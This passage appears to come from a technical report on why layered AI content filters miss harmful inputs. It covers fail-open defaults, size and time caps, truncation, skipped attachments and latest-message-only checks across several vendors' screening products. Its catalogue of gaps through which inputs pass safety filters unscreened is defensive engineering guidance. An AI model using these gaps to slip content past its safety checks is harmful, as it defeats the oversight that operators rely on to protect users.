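Designers of screening layers follow the same logic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system whose second stage is a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The first stage can raise more false alarms because it escalates the exchanges it flags instead of refusing them, and about 10% of traffic reaches the second stage. If the operator in the example could lower the gate's threshold until it flagged 99% of harmful inputs, the system would catch between 94% and 95% of them instead of at most 70%. The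 second stage would have many more harmless inputs to judge, so the operator has to weigh the cost of running it against the additional harmful inputs caught.

An over-flagging gate is in effect the stricter of the two tiers, although it may be much less accurate. Recall depends on the gate rarely clearing anything that the second stage would have flagged.

The comparison with face detection is limited because people who want to get past a filter adapt to it, while faces don't adapt to a detector. A gate that flags 99% of the harmful inputs in a test set may flag a smaller share of harmful inputs a month later.

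A gate can be more than a yes-or-no filter. The first stages in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* can block, pass or escalate an input, so recall can't exceed the share of harmful inputs that they don't pass. An operator could also block everything the cheap tier flags and send the rest to the stricter, more expensive tier. With nested verdicts, that would catch 95%, but if the cheap tier flags 1% of traffic, the expensive tier must judge the other 99%, which defeats the purpose of the cascade.

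### Tiers that receive different inputs

All these calculations assume that two tiers screening the same input receive the same text. Often they don't, and the mismatch can lower effective recall even if neither classifier changes.

Size caps are the simplest case. If the stricter tier screens documents of up to 10,000 tokens and the looser one up to 100,000, only the looser tier screens documents between those lengths. In a cascade, a small cap on the gate can keep a long document from reaching a second stage that could have screened it. Caps with the same number can also differ if they use different units. Limits of 10,000 characters and 10,000 bytes are the same for plain English text, but a Thai character normally takes three bytes, so a Thai document reaches the byte limit at a third of the length.

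Time limits have a similar effect. The stricter tier is often the larger and slower model, so if both tiers have a two-second limit, it times out first during a burst of traffic. Longer inputs also take longer to judge, so a time limit acts like a size cap that shrinks when the service is busy. An input that the stricter tier normally judges may then get only the looser tier's verdict.

Differences in parsing and truncation are harder to spot because both tiers return verdicts. One tier might extract the text from an attached file while the other receives only the file name, or one might process a whole document while the other cuts it to fit. If a harmful passage is equally likely to appear anywhere in a 40,000-token document and the stricter tier processes only the first 10,000 tokens, the passage is in its input about a quarter of the time. Its recall on such documents is then about 0.24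 (0.25 × 0.95), far below the looser tier's 0.70 if that tier processes everything. No verdict is missing, so u is zero and the loss is entirely in s.

One tier may also receive the whole conversation while the other receives only the last message. A message like "now do the same for the second one" can't be understood without the messages before it. A looser tier that has read them may flag it when the stricter tier has no reason to, so the verdicts are no longer nested. Something similar happens with outputs when one tier checks a reply piece by piece as it appears and the other judges it as a whole.

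An input may also reach the model by more than one route. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how 40 popular open-source AI agents check what language models return. Of these, 28 had checks that covered the main path through the program but not the others. SWE-agent, a coding agent, enforces a rule of one action per reply only when the model returns its action in one particular format.

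Lastly, a looser setting can replace a stricter one. A developer may relax the threshold for one customer, and other requests may then inherit the new value. Or two parts of a program may both set the threshold, and the later value takes effect. The stricter tier is still in the code, and the operator may still count it as part of the system.

The table applies some of these differences to an invented service. Its stricter tier reads only the last message, up to 10,000 tokens. Its looser tier reads the whole conversation and cuts it off at 100,000 tokens. Neither tier accepts images.

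| Input | Stricter tier | Looser tier | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question on a quiet day | Judges it | Judges it | Both tiers |
| The same question during a traffic peak | Times out | Judges it | Looser tier alone |
| Contract of 40,000 tokens | Rejects it as too large | Judges it | Looser tier alone |
| Archive of 200,000 tokens | Rejects it as too large | Judges the first half | Looser tier, on half the text |
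| Follow-up that depends on earlier messages | Judges the last message | Judges the conversation | Both tiers, on different texts |
| Request from a customer on the looser setting | Does not run | Judges it | Looser tier alone |
| Photograph | Never receives it | Never receives it | The no-verdict rule |

The first row is the only one in which both tiers check the same thing. An operator can draw up such a table from the configuration alone, but would still need to measure how much of the harmful traffic falls in each row.

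### Why the loss does not show

A loss of this size is hard to see in the usual records because a skipped check is often logged as a pass. Weng and colleagues describe an optional policy checker in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, that uses a language model to judge whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. If the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails, the checker returns an ordinary "allow" instead of an error, so two later guards that would stop the action after an error are not triggered.

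They found 146 cases of fail-open handling in 30 of the 40 systems and judged 23 of them technically exploitable. In only one of those 23 would repairing the fail-open handling have made the attack harder. But harmless cases distort the records as much as exploitable ones, because any count of "allow" verdicts includes checks that never happened.

Coverage figures, which give the share of inputs on which a tier returned a verdict, can mislead in the same way. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) describes a routing component that falls back on a default route when it can't interpret its own reply. Its effective coverage is therefore 100% by construction, and it deferred none of the 30,240 inputs in the test. A dashboard tracking such a component would show perfect coverage however often the component failed.

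Even an accurate coverage figure can be falsely reassuring, because coverage is measured over all traffic and u over harmful inputs only. Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its stricter tier flags 950 of these and mistakenly flags 1% of the harmless ones, for a total of 10,940 flags. A new size cap then leaves the tier with no verdict on 30% of harmful inputs and 1.5% of harmless ones, and the system fails open, so these inputs get through. Coverage is still 98.5%, but the number of harmful inputs that get through each day has risen from 50 to 335.

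The flag rate falls only from 1.09% to 1.05% of traffic, because most flags were false alarms on short messages and those continue as before. Reviewers who checked every flag by hand would notice that correct flags had fallen from 950 to 665. But they would see the same fall if 30% fewer people had sent harmful inputs, and a team that has just improved its product may well prefer that explanation. A gap is harder to see in the totals when it is more concentrated on harmful inputs. A 30% gap that affected all inputs equally would cut total flags from 10,940 to about 7,660.

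The recall figure doesn't help either, because operators usually calculate it from the inputs that the tier judged. The stricter tier flags 665 of the 700 harmful inputs that it still judges, so its recall remains 0.95. The contrast is greater in the cascade with nested verdicts, where the second stage flags all 700 harmful inputs that reach it, for a measured recall of 100%, while the whole system misses 30% of all harmful inputs.

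Medical researchers often make the same mistake. According to Stahlmann and colleagues, most diagnostic studies exclude missing and inconclusive results or handle them with simple methods that bias the accuracy figures. Researchers also bias the figures when they confirm the diagnosis mainly in patients with a positive test. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an invented example of 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if those patients are typical of their groups, about 67 patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer, so the scan caught only 57% of all cancers.

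*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a study of blood clots in the lung in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the reference test. Screening teams have a similar problem when they review the inputs that a tier flags but few of those it clears, because their recall figure leaves out the harmful inputs they never review.

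## Documented behaviour on timeouts and errors

Many makers of filters publish what their filter does when it fails. Most of the filters described below let the input proceed by default, but they differ in whether the customer's program receives any sign that the check didn't run.

### A successful reply with an error inside

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for running OpenAI's models, has a content filter that checks both the user's prompt and the model's reply. According to the October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a request still completes without filtering if the filter is down or can't finish in time. The customer's program receives the reply with HTTP status 200, which indicates success, and an error object with the code `content_filter_error` and the message "The contents are not filtered".

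This still held in the spring of 2026. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* had almost the same wording on 26 April, as did a page Microsoft maintained in November 2025 for Azure AI Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. The platform has since become Microsoft Foundry, where customers set up filters as "guardrails". Microsoft's two guides to these guardrails from June 2026 don't mention outages. However, Microsoft says the guardrails use classifiers from Azure AI Content Safety, as the November 2025 filter did, so the April wording probably still applies.

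The name of the field containing the error object changed from `content_filter_result` in the two older pages to `content_filter_results` in the newer one. If the service now uses the plural, a program that checks only the singular will miss the error and treat the completion as screened. The change may only correct a typo, since Microsoft already used the plural for ordinary results in 2024, but checking both fields is safer.

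When the filter blocks a prompt, the program receives status 400, which signals a faulty request. When it blocks a completion, the status is 200 and the `finish_reason` field contains `content_filter`. In Microsoft's example of an unfiltered completion, the status is also 200, but the finish reason is `length`, which means that the model reached its length limit. A program that checks only the status and finish reason will miss the error object and let the completion through, so Microsoft advises customers to check for that object as well.

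A program can also look for evidence that the filter ran. With annotations on, an ordinary response contains a severity rating for each of four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm). The program can treat a completion missing any of these ratings as unjudged, whatever the error field is called. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

Microsoft's only example of a filter failure shows a completion that arrives in one piece. Many chatbots stream completions instead, so the user can read each part as the model writes it. If the program checks for the error only at the end of the stream, the user has already read the unfiltered text.

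A brief failure can also have lasting effects. In a chat, the program normally sends the earlier messages to the model along with each new one, but according to Microsoft, the filter checks the latest user message for the four categories. A message that went unscreened during a ten-second outage can therefore stay in the conversation for an hour, and on this description the filter would never screen it. An operator could fix this by screening the message before the next turn or removing it from the history.

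### When the reply shows nothing

Model Armor is Google's screening service for prompts and responses. Customers can connect it to the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, through which they use Google's Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, as it stood on 2 October 2026, lists three conditions under which the platform skips screening and continues with the request:

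- Model Armor isn't available in a region where the platform operates.
- Model Armor is temporarily unreachable.
- An error occurs within Model Armor.

Google acknowledges that gaps in Model Armor's availability can "occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses". "Occasionally" fits a short outage, but Model Armor screens none of the harmful inputs that the platform processes in a region until Google introduces it there.

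Some configuration errors stop a request. Customers save their filter settings in a template, and if the platform routes a request to a region that has Model Armor but not the template, the request fails with the error "Template not found". In the mode that blocks violations, the platform also reports permission and quota problems. But a request goes through unscreened if the platform routes it to a region without Model Armor.

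This makes some sense because a customer can create a missing template but can't repair Google's servers, and Google says it built the integration for high availability. Microsoft makes a similar distinction in Foundry, where a request that names a nonexistent guardrail returns an error. Customers of both companies are therefore more likely to find out about their own mistakes than about an outage.

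A normal response can mean that Model Armor cleared the input, flagged it without blocking it, or never ran. When Model Armor blocks a prompt, the response includes a block reason that names Model Armor, but Google Cloud describes no corresponding field for a skipped check. The command that switches on project-wide screening starts it in an inspect-only mode, which flags inputs without blocking them.

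Customers have to enable Cloud Logging, Google's service for storing logs, to see the screening results. Google doesn't say whether a skipped check leaves a log entry. The safest approach is to match each request with its screening result and count any request without one as unjudged.

Google also suggests testing the connection with a prompt that deliberately violates the customer's settings. If Model Armor blocks the prompt, screening was working in that region at that moment. An operator who repeated the test every five minutes would soon find a region without Model Armor, but would have only a one-in-five chance of catching a one-minute outage. The test also wouldn't reveal a failure caused by a harmless-looking document that crashes the filter.

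### Separate settings for separate failures

Cisco's DefenseClaw screens the prompts and actions of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Before the agent acts, a small script called a hook queries a separate program, the gateway, to find out whether to allow the action. As of 11 May 2026, Cisco's *Fail modes* describes separate settings for when the gateway returns a bad response and when it can't be reached.

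A bad answer is an error code in the 400s, garbled data, or a reply without a decision. The setting `hook_fail_mode` determines what the hook does next. With the default, "open", the hook allows the action, prints a warning and logs the failure. If the operator sets it to "closed", the hook blocks the action.

That setting has no effect if the gateway is unreachable or returns a server error (a code in the 500s). The hook then allows the action with a warning, unless the operator has also set `DEFENSECLAW_STRICT_AVAILABILITY` to 1.

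Cisco treats the two failures differently because they usually have different causes. It thinks a bad answer probably means misconfiguration, which the operator should hear about "loudly". An unreachable gateway may only be restarting, and Cisco considers it worse to disable a developer's tool than to have "a brief observability gap". That phrase understates the problem, because the gateway also can't block anything during the gap.

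The split between bad answers and an unreachable gateway doesn't always match the cause of the failure. An overloaded web server may reply with code 429 (too many requests) or 503 (service unavailable). If the gateway did the same, a 429 would count as a bad answer and a 503 as an unreachable gateway, so the same overload could lead to opposite decisions.

Cisco recommends the open defaults for developers' laptops, automated build machines and ordinary single-customer production systems. For a "strict" single-customer system, it recommends "closed" for bad answers but leaves the other setting off, so the system still fails open when the gateway is down. An operator who has chosen "closed" may not expect this. Cisco recommends both settings only for regulated services with several customers, and it warns that the agent will then refuse to run even during a brief restart.

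The configuration file still contains two older fields, `claude_code.fail_mode` and `codex.fail_mode`, which default to "closed". Operators can edit them, but the hooks ignore them. An auditor could read "closed" in the file while the hooks fail open. Cisco warns about these fields and labels them in its editor. An operator can check the actual behaviour by stopping the gateway in a test environment and seeing whether the agent can still act.

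### Libraries that continue after an error

Developers can also build a screening layer into their own program with a guardrail library, a package of ready-made checks. OpenAI publishes one called OpenAI Guardrails, which it labels a preview. By default, the library stops a request when a check finds a violation, according to OpenAI's *Tripwires*. But if the check itself fails to run, OpenAI says the request continues and the result contains `tripwire_triggered=False`. A check that ran and found no violation gives the same value, so this field, like a true-or-false `flagged` variable, cannot distinguish a failed check from a passed one.

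OpenAI's example of such a failure is an invalid model name. If a developer mistypes the name of the model that judges inputs, the check never runs and every result reads "not triggered". Unlike a timeout, this failure lasts until someone corrects the name. Testing with one prompt that the check should block would reveal the mistake, but tests that use only harmless prompts would appear to succeed.

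Developers can change this by setting `raise_guardrail_errors` to true, which makes a failed check raise an exception. The system may still not fail closed, because a handler elsewhere in the program may catch the exception and continue. The default was the same in October 2025, when OpenAI hosted the documentation at another address. OpenAI also documents this default for the library's TypeScript version.

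OpenAI's names for the two modes are confusing. It calls the default "fail-safe" and the strict mode "fail-secure", which follows locksmiths' usage rather than that of most computer security engineers.

The default also affects which messages stay in the conversation history. OpenAI advises developers to add a message to the history only after the guardrails pass, because the program will otherwise resend a blocked message to the model on every later turn. In its sample code, an exception keeps a blocked message out of the history. If the check itself fails, it raises no exception by default, so the program would add the unchecked message to the history.

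A library from the security company Mend has the same default and a setting of the same name, but its results show whether a check failed or simply found nothing. According to Mend's *Error handling* (as of 22 May 2026), a failed check produces `execution_failed=True` along with the original error. The request still proceeds unless the developer's program reads that field and acts on it.

Mend's library doesn't block detected violations by default either, according to Mend's *Enforcement*. It returns the result for the program to act on. A developer who wants the library to block both harmful inputs and those it fails to evaluate must change two settings. Changing only `suppress_enforcement` produces a filter that blocks flagged inputs but still passes those it fails to evaluate. In a demonstration without failures, this filter looks the same as one that fails closed.

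### Filters that block by default

cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide* describes a plugin that connects AI agents to Prisma AIRS, a screening service from the security company Palo Alto Networks. A GitHub user hosts the guide, so it may not be Palo Alto's own documentation. As of 31 March 2026, the plugin fails closed by default after an API error (a failed call to the service), a timeout or a network problem.

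The effect of failing closed depends on the part of the plugin. One part discards the user's message before it enters the conversation history, another replaces the agent's reply with an apology, and a third blocks the agent from using tools. A fourth substitutes a "block" verdict, which other parts use to stop sensitive tools and file changes and to warn the model to be extremely careful, so its effect is closer to restricting the service than to stopping it completely.

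The substitute verdict has the category "scan-failure", and none of its fields for particular threats, such as malicious code, indicates a detection. Operators can therefore distinguish failures from real detections, but a dashboard that counts only "block" verdicts would make an outage look like a wave of attacks. The guide counts timeouts among the failures, but the `timeout` field in its sample record is "false", so the error message is a better indication of the cause.

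Some of the plugin's checks have a "probabilistic" mode, in which the model decides whether to request a scan. The plugin rejects settings that combine this mode with failing closed. If the model doesn't request a scan during an outage, no scan fails, so the rule for failed scans never applies. Similarly, a fail-closed rule doesn't apply to a file that never reaches the filter.

Two OpenAI employees and one from Amazon Web Services designed *PolicyGuard*, the filter against leaks to AI coding tools. It also fails closed, blocking the prompt on timeouts, unreadable answers and unreachable services. It does the same when the classifier returns a decision other than "allow", "block" or "review", so a new or misspelt decision can't pass as an "allow".

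### The defaults side by side

Makers revise their online documentation without much notice, so the table gives the date of each version.

| System | Trigger | Default behaviour | Signal to the caller | Date of the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | Filter down or too slow | Fails open | Status 200 with an error object | Microsoft, 26 April 2026 |
| Model Armor in the Agent Platform | Not available in the region, unreachable, or internal error | Fails open | None documented in the response | Google Cloud, 2 October 2026 |
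| Model Armor in the Agent Platform | Template missing from the region | Request fails | "Template not found" | Google Cloud, 2 October 2026 |
| DefenseClaw | Bad answer from the gateway | Fails open | Warning and log entry | Cisco, 11 May 2026 |
| DefenseClaw | Gateway unreachable | Fails open | Warning | Cisco, 11 May 2026 |
| Prisma AIRS plugin | API error, timeout or network problem | Fails closed | Block, apology, or "scan-failure" verdict | cdot65, 31 March 2026 |
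| OpenAI Guardrails | Check fails to run | Fails open | `tripwire_triggered=False` | OpenAI, 12 February 2026 |
| Mend's library | Check fails to run | Fails open | `execution_failed=True` | Mend, 22 May 2026 |
| PolicyGuard | Timeout, unreadable answer, API error or unknown decision | Fails closed | "Block" decision | *PolicyGuard*, August 2026 |

Five of these seven systems fail open by default, but the sample is too small and unsystematic to represent the industry. One likely reason for the pattern is that a general-purpose filter has the same default for a homework helper and a bank, although the cost rule may favour opposite choices for them. PolicyGuard's designers had a single hazard in mind, so they could choose a default to suit it.

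Filter makers probably also have a commercial incentive to fail open. Customers complain when a filter fails closed and stops their products, but they may not notice the harm when it fails open, and they bear most of that harm themselves. An open default therefore doesn't show that the maker judged failing open to be right for a particular customer's hazard.

### How often the filters fail

Documentation of this kind describes intended behaviour, and the software may behave differently after an update or because of a bug. It also gives no failure rates. Microsoft doesn't say how long the filter has before the request completes without it. For Foundry's guardrails, Microsoft gives a typical delay of 50 to 100 milliseconds at each checkpoint, but readers can't tell from this figure how often a check takes far longer.

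Operators can count some failures themselves using Azure's error objects, DefenseClaw's log or Mend's `execution_failed` field. From these counts they can work out what share of inputs was judged, but not how many of the unjudged inputs were harmful.

The research paper *PolicyGuard* reports a rate for one cause of missing verdicts. Its main classifier is meant to answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data, and did so for 834 of the 927 invented prompts in a final test. The evaluation used a more forgiving method to extract the decision from the other 93 answers, about 10%. The published results include those 93 answers. They show that the filter stopped 96.5% of sensitive prompts and blocked 3.0% of harmless ones by mistake.

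The paper's rule is to block a prompt when the answer isn't valid JSON, though presumably only if lenient parsing also fails. If the filter had blocked all 93 prompts with badly formatted answers, and those prompts were spread evenly over the test, the share of harmless prompts blocked would have risen from 3% to about 13%. The share of sensitive prompts blocked was already above 96%, so it would barely have changed. Here, better parsing mattered far more than the choice between failing open and failing closed.

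The failure rate also depends heavily on the classifier. With the same instructions, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave badly formatted answers to 15.5% of the prompts, while Ministral 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave none. However, the latter two stopped fewer sensitive prompts than the main classifier, at 89.7% and 86.4%. Switching classifiers to eliminate missing verdicts can therefore lower effective recall.

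The paper doesn't report how often the ten-second time limit expired. Half of the main classifier's answers arrived within 0.67 seconds and 95% within 2.4 seconds, so a two-second limit would have left at least 5% of the prompts without a verdict, even without an outage.

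## Documented behaviour on size caps, unsupported inputs and overriding settings

A filter that is working normally can still leave an input unexamined if the input is too long, is a type of file the filter doesn't read, or arrives with a setting that turns the filter off. Unlike an outage, these gaps keep affecting the same kinds of input until somebody changes the configuration. Google's Model Armor has all three, and Google documents them in some detail.

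### How Model Armor treats a long prompt

Model Armor runs several filters on each input, and each has its own size cap. Until late August 2026, Google Cloud listed a cap of 10,000 tokens for three of them. One looks for prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. Another, called "responsible AI", looks for hate speech, harassment, and sexual or dangerous content, and the third looks for child sexual abuse material. A fourth filter, for sensitive data such as card numbers, had a cap of 130,000 tokens. Model Armor also skipped any file or text larger than 4 MB.

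Suppose a user submitted a 40,000-token prompt under those rules. At Google's estimate of four characters per token, that would be 160,000 characters, or about 0.16 MB of English text, well under the 4 MB cap. The prompt would be within the sensitive-data filter's cap, so that filter would return `MATCH_FOUND` or `NO_MATCH_FOUND` as usual. It would be too long for the other three filters, each of which would return `MATCH_FOUND` if it detected something and `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` if it didn't.

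A filter can find a match in an oversized prompt only if it examines some of it, so "skipped" is slightly inaccurate. The value seems to mean that the filter found nothing in the part it examined. Google doesn't say which part that was. If it was the first 10,000 tokens, three quarters of the prompt went unexamined.

On 25 August 2026, Google raised the three lower caps to 65,536 tokens, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. All four filters now return an ordinary verdict on the 40,000-token prompt, but prompts that exceed a filter's cap still have the same problem. The table applies the current caps to English text.

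| Filter | Cap in tokens | Prompt of 40,000 | Prompt of 100,000 | Prompt of 150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and jailbreaks | 65,536 | Match or no match | Match or "skipped" | Match or "skipped" |
| Responsible AI | 65,536 | Match or no match | Match or "skipped" | Match or "skipped" |
| Child sexual abuse material | 65,536 | Match or no match | Match or "skipped" | Match or "skipped" |
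| Sensitive data | 130,000 | Match or no match | Match or no match | Match or "skipped" |

The sensitive-data cap is set in bytes, at 0.5 MB, which Google Cloud converts to about 130,000 tokens of English. A Thai document therefore reaches it at about 175,000 characters, compared with about 520,000 for an English one.

The 4 MB cap now applies only to files and images. Files must also stay within the token caps, because Model Armor counts the tokens in the text it extracts from them. A 300-page PDF can be smaller than 4 MB and still contain 150,000 tokens.

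The filter for malicious web addresses scans only the first 256 addresses in an input. Google describes a "skipped" value for the token caps but none for addresses after the 256th. An operator who accepts documents with long lists of links could count the links first and treat any document with more than 256 as unjudged.

The caps also depend on how the customer's program sends the text. Model Armor has no token cap when it screens streamed text in real time, but the usual caps apply when it collects the stream in a buffer first.

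A higher cap means fewer missing verdicts, but the filters may not work as well on 60,000 tokens as on 6,000. Google's release note gives no error rates for the longer inputs, so operators would have to test the filters at that length to know how accurate the verdicts are.

Customers who ran a screening product from the company Arthur on their own servers had to raise the cap of its toxicity check from 1,200 to 8,000 tokens themselves, according to the product's release notes, *July 31, 2025* (Tatsumi, 2025). Anyone who missed the note would have kept the old cap after updating the software.

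### What the combined result reports

Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult* defines two fields that summarise the results of Model Armor's filters. `filterMatchState` is `MATCH_FOUND` if at least one filter found a match and `NO_MATCH_FOUND` if none did. `invocationResult` shows whether the filters ran. It is `SUCCESS` if all of them ran, `PARTIAL` if some skipped the input or failed, and `FAILURE` if all of them skipped the input or failed.

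If the filters find nothing in the 100,000-token prompt, the first field should therefore be `NO_MATCH_FOUND` and the second `PARTIAL`. This is an inference from the definitions, not a published example. Google says `NO_MATCH_FOUND` means the "input passed all filters", which would be wrong here because three of the four didn't complete their check. If the customer had left the sensitive-data filter off, no filter would have completed its check, and the result should be `NO_MATCH_FOUND` with `FAILURE`.

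A program that reads only the first field will let both prompts through. TrueFoundry's *google model armor* describes a connector that blocks content when `filterMatchState` is `MATCH_FOUND` and also checks each filter's own result for a match. That rule catches every reported match, but a program that looks only for matches can't detect a skipped check. It is safer to require evidence that the check was complete:

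```
if filterMatchState is MATCH_FOUND:
    stop(input)
else if filterMatchState is NO_MATCH_FOUND
        and invocationResult is SUCCESS:
    let_proceed(input)
else:
    apply_no_verdict_rule(input)
```

Customers can also switch on a template option, `IgnorePartialInvocationFailures`, which Google Cloud says means "partial detector failures should be ignored". Model Armor copies this option into its result. An operator should check how the calling program responds to it before switching it on, because the option could cancel the protection in the code above.

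`EXECUTION_SKIPPED` can also result from a server error or a permission problem, so the program has to check the accompanying message for the cause. For an oversized input, the message is "Detection skipped as token limit exceeded." A retry may succeed after a server error, but an oversized prompt will exceed the limit again unless it is shortened.

In one case, a filter reports a skip even though it found a match. Since 28 September 2026, Google has offered a preview of exclusion rules, which list words and patterns that should not count as matches because they cause false alarms. Model Armor applies these rules only to the first 0.5 MB of an input. If the input is larger and a filter finds a match that no exclusion rule covers in that first part, the filter returns `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` instead of `MATCH_FOUND`. Google says this "helps ensure safety", which is true only if the caller stops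 skipped inputs. An operator who fails open on every skip would let these inputs through. Their q is probably much higher than for other skips, so they need their own rule. Model Armor gives them a separate message that mentions exclusion rules.

### From no error to an explicit skip

In June 2025, Google Cloud gave a cap of 2,000 tokens for prompt injection detection and explained that above a filter's cap "the accuracy of the detection is reduced, but no error is returned". If the filters found nothing in a 40,000-token prompt, the caller presumably saw the same result as for a short, harmless question.

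A caller could have counted the tokens and compared them with the published caps, but this was awkward because Google's figures differed. A release note of 28 May 2025 listed a cap of 2,000 tokens for all filters, while the June documentation listed 10,000 for the responsible AI and child sexual abuse material filters.

Google introduced the explicit value on 28 July 2025 and raised the prompt-injection cap to 10,000 tokens the same day. At first, the sensitive-data filter was to report a skip for every oversized input, even if it contained a match. By August 2026, Google described all the filters as behaving the same way, with a match taking priority over a skip.

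The caller can now tell an incomplete check from a clear result, which makes it practical to count each filter's skips and estimate q for oversized inputs alone. The caller can also block each oversized input, send it to a reviewer or split it into shorter pieces.

Existing programs don't benefit automatically. A program written in June 2025 that searches for `MATCH_FOUND` still runs without errors and still passes oversized inputs. Google's release note calls the new value `SKIP_DETECTION`, but the current reference lists only `EXECUTION_SKIPPED`, so a program that searches for the first name would miss the second. Requiring `SUCCESS` avoids the problem because the check doesn't depend on the name of the failure value.

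According to *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's responses don't include the result of each Model Armor filter. Customers who use Model Armor through the platform have to look in Cloud Logging or call Model Armor directly to get those results.

### The same choice in web firewalls

Web application firewalls, which screen requests to websites, have had size caps for much longer. Amazon's AWS WAF examines the body of a request only up to a limit, and the customer can choose how a rule handles a larger body. "Continue" applies the rule to the part within the limit, "Match" treats the request as matching the rule, and "No match" treats it as not matching.

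Whether "Match" fails open or closed depends on the rule. It blocks every oversized request if the rule blocks requests that contain malicious code, but admits every oversized request if the rule admits requests that contain a trusted phrase.

Administrators can set ModSecurity, an open-source firewall, to reject a request whose body exceeds the size limit, or to process the part that fits and let the rest through unexamined.

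Model Armor's treatment of long prompts is closest to "Continue" and to ModSecurity's partial processing, since it can still report a match in an oversized input. But Model Armor leaves the decision to the caller, which is more flexible because a caller can treat a lawyer's contract differently from an anonymous upload. The drawback is that every program that calls Model Armor directly has to handle the skip correctly, whereas a firewall administrator sets the policy in one place.

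### Attachments and images

Many companies call filters through a gateway, a program that forwards requests to several models and filters. The gateway controls what the filter receives. LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor* describes how this popular gateway submits attachments to Model Armor. Since version 1.92.0, LiteLLM has sent PDFs, Office documents and plain text along with the user's message. By default, it fails closed on documents that it recognises but can't submit, though the customer can change this with `fail_on_error`.

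| Attachment | Default | With `fail_on_error: false` |
|---|---|---|
| Link or reference to a file stored elsewhere | Blocks the request | Passes it unscanned |
| Document larger than 4 MB | Blocks the request | Passes it unscanned |
| Document that LiteLLM can't decode | Blocks the request | Passes it unscanned |
| Document on which Model Armor returns an error | Blocks the request | Skips that attachment and scans the others |
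| Image included in the request | Passes it unscanned | Passes it unscanned |

The single setting covers causes with very different risks. A customer who sets it to "false" so that the service keeps running during a Model Armor outage also lets every oversized document through, even when Model Armor is working. LiteLLM offers a narrower setting, `skip_unscannable_attachments`, that lets through files that are only references. LiteLLM still blocks oversized documents and requests that produce an error.

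Images pass under either setting. Model Armor has been able to screen images in preview since June 2026, but according to LiteLLM, the interface it uses does not support them. An image can therefore get through even though Model Armor might have been able to screen it.

LiteLLM also has a trial mode that records what Model Armor finds without blocking anything. This mode doesn't scan documents included in the request, so an operator who uses it to estimate how many requests the filter would block will get a figure for text only. After the operator switches enforcement on, blocked attachments may make the actual number higher than the estimate.

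Other connections to Model Armor have other gaps, so a system that uses it may not screen PDFs. Bifrost, another gateway, sends Model Armor text but not the contents of files. Google Cloud says that in Google's own platform, Model Armor doesn't support prompts that contain documents, and that customers must call it directly to screen a PDF.

Bugs can have the same effect. According to Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor*, the gateway maker released a fix on 6 August 2026 for its screening plugins, which had failed to extract the prompt from one format of OpenAI request. Until version 3.14, Kong adds, the plugin for Model Armor silently ignored any result from a type of filter it didn't recognise. The plugin now blocks the request.

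### Routes that leave no trace

API7's AISIX gateway fails closed by default when it can't complete a check, and records the reason if the operator has set it to fail open. But API7's *Guardrail Behavior* warns that no guardrail runs on the gateway's routes for uploading and downloading files. A forbidden phrase that the gateway would block in a chat message gets through in a file, whatever the fail-open setting.

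AISIX's logs don't show that an uploaded file went unchecked. The guardrail fields for the file request are left empty, with no marker for the missing check, and they may also be empty for a request that the guardrails examined and cleared. An operator who calculates coverage only from recorded failures would therefore count every uploaded file as checked. API7 advises customers to screen files before they reach the gateway.

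API7 notes that the gateway does scan requests to start a batch job, in which a model processes many prompts at once. In OpenAI's version of the interface, however, the customer uploads the prompts in a file beforehand, and the request only refers to that file. The gateway could therefore scan the whole request without reading any of the prompts.

Long streamed replies can leave a similar gap in the records. AISIX holds a reply until the guardrail has examined it, up to a default limit of 262,144 bytes, and blocks longer replies. For some guardrails, the operator can choose to release longer replies instead. AISIX then sends them without a complete check and doesn't record a bypass, because the operator chose this behaviour. Operators who choose this option need to count long replies separately.

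### Filters that examine only the latest message

A filter may also examine only part of a conversation, as Azure OpenAI's does with the latest user message. In October 2024, the only check Microsoft listed for documents that the developer had marked with special tags was an optional one for hidden instructions. On this description, the filter would not check a tagged document for violence if it was outside the latest user message. Microsoft also excluded prompts and transcripts processed by Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. These details may no longer be accurate, so operators should test a few of their own conversations before relying on them.

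Kong's plugin also checks only the last user message by default, which Kong recommends "for highest accuracy". AISIX examines the whole conversation unless the customer chooses the latest turn. API7 says the narrower option is useful for coding assistants, which resend the entire conversation with each request. Otherwise, one old message that matches a rule can block every later request, even if the new messages are harmless.

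The meaning of "latest" varies by product. API7 defines the latest turn as everything after the model's last reply, except system messages, which contain the developer's instructions. This definition includes tool results, such as a web page an agent has just opened. Microsoft's 2024 description mentions only the latest user content. Two tiers could therefore both examine "the latest message" while only one examines the web page.

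The narrower choice is safe only if the filter judged the earlier messages properly when they were new, which it may not have done during an outage. It can also be unsafe when the operator tightens the rules during a conversation, because the model still receives old messages that the filter cleared under the looser rules.

### When one setting replaces another

Google's platform allows customers to set screening rules in three places. Floor settings apply to a whole project, a template applies to an individual request that names it, and the platform has safety filters of its own. Google publishes a precedence table for the possible combinations:

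| Template in the request? | Platform filters configured? | Floor settings configured? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either | The request returns an error |
| Yes | No | Either | Model Armor uses the template, and the platform ignores its own filters |
| No | Yes | Yes | Both run, and the most restrictive result applies |
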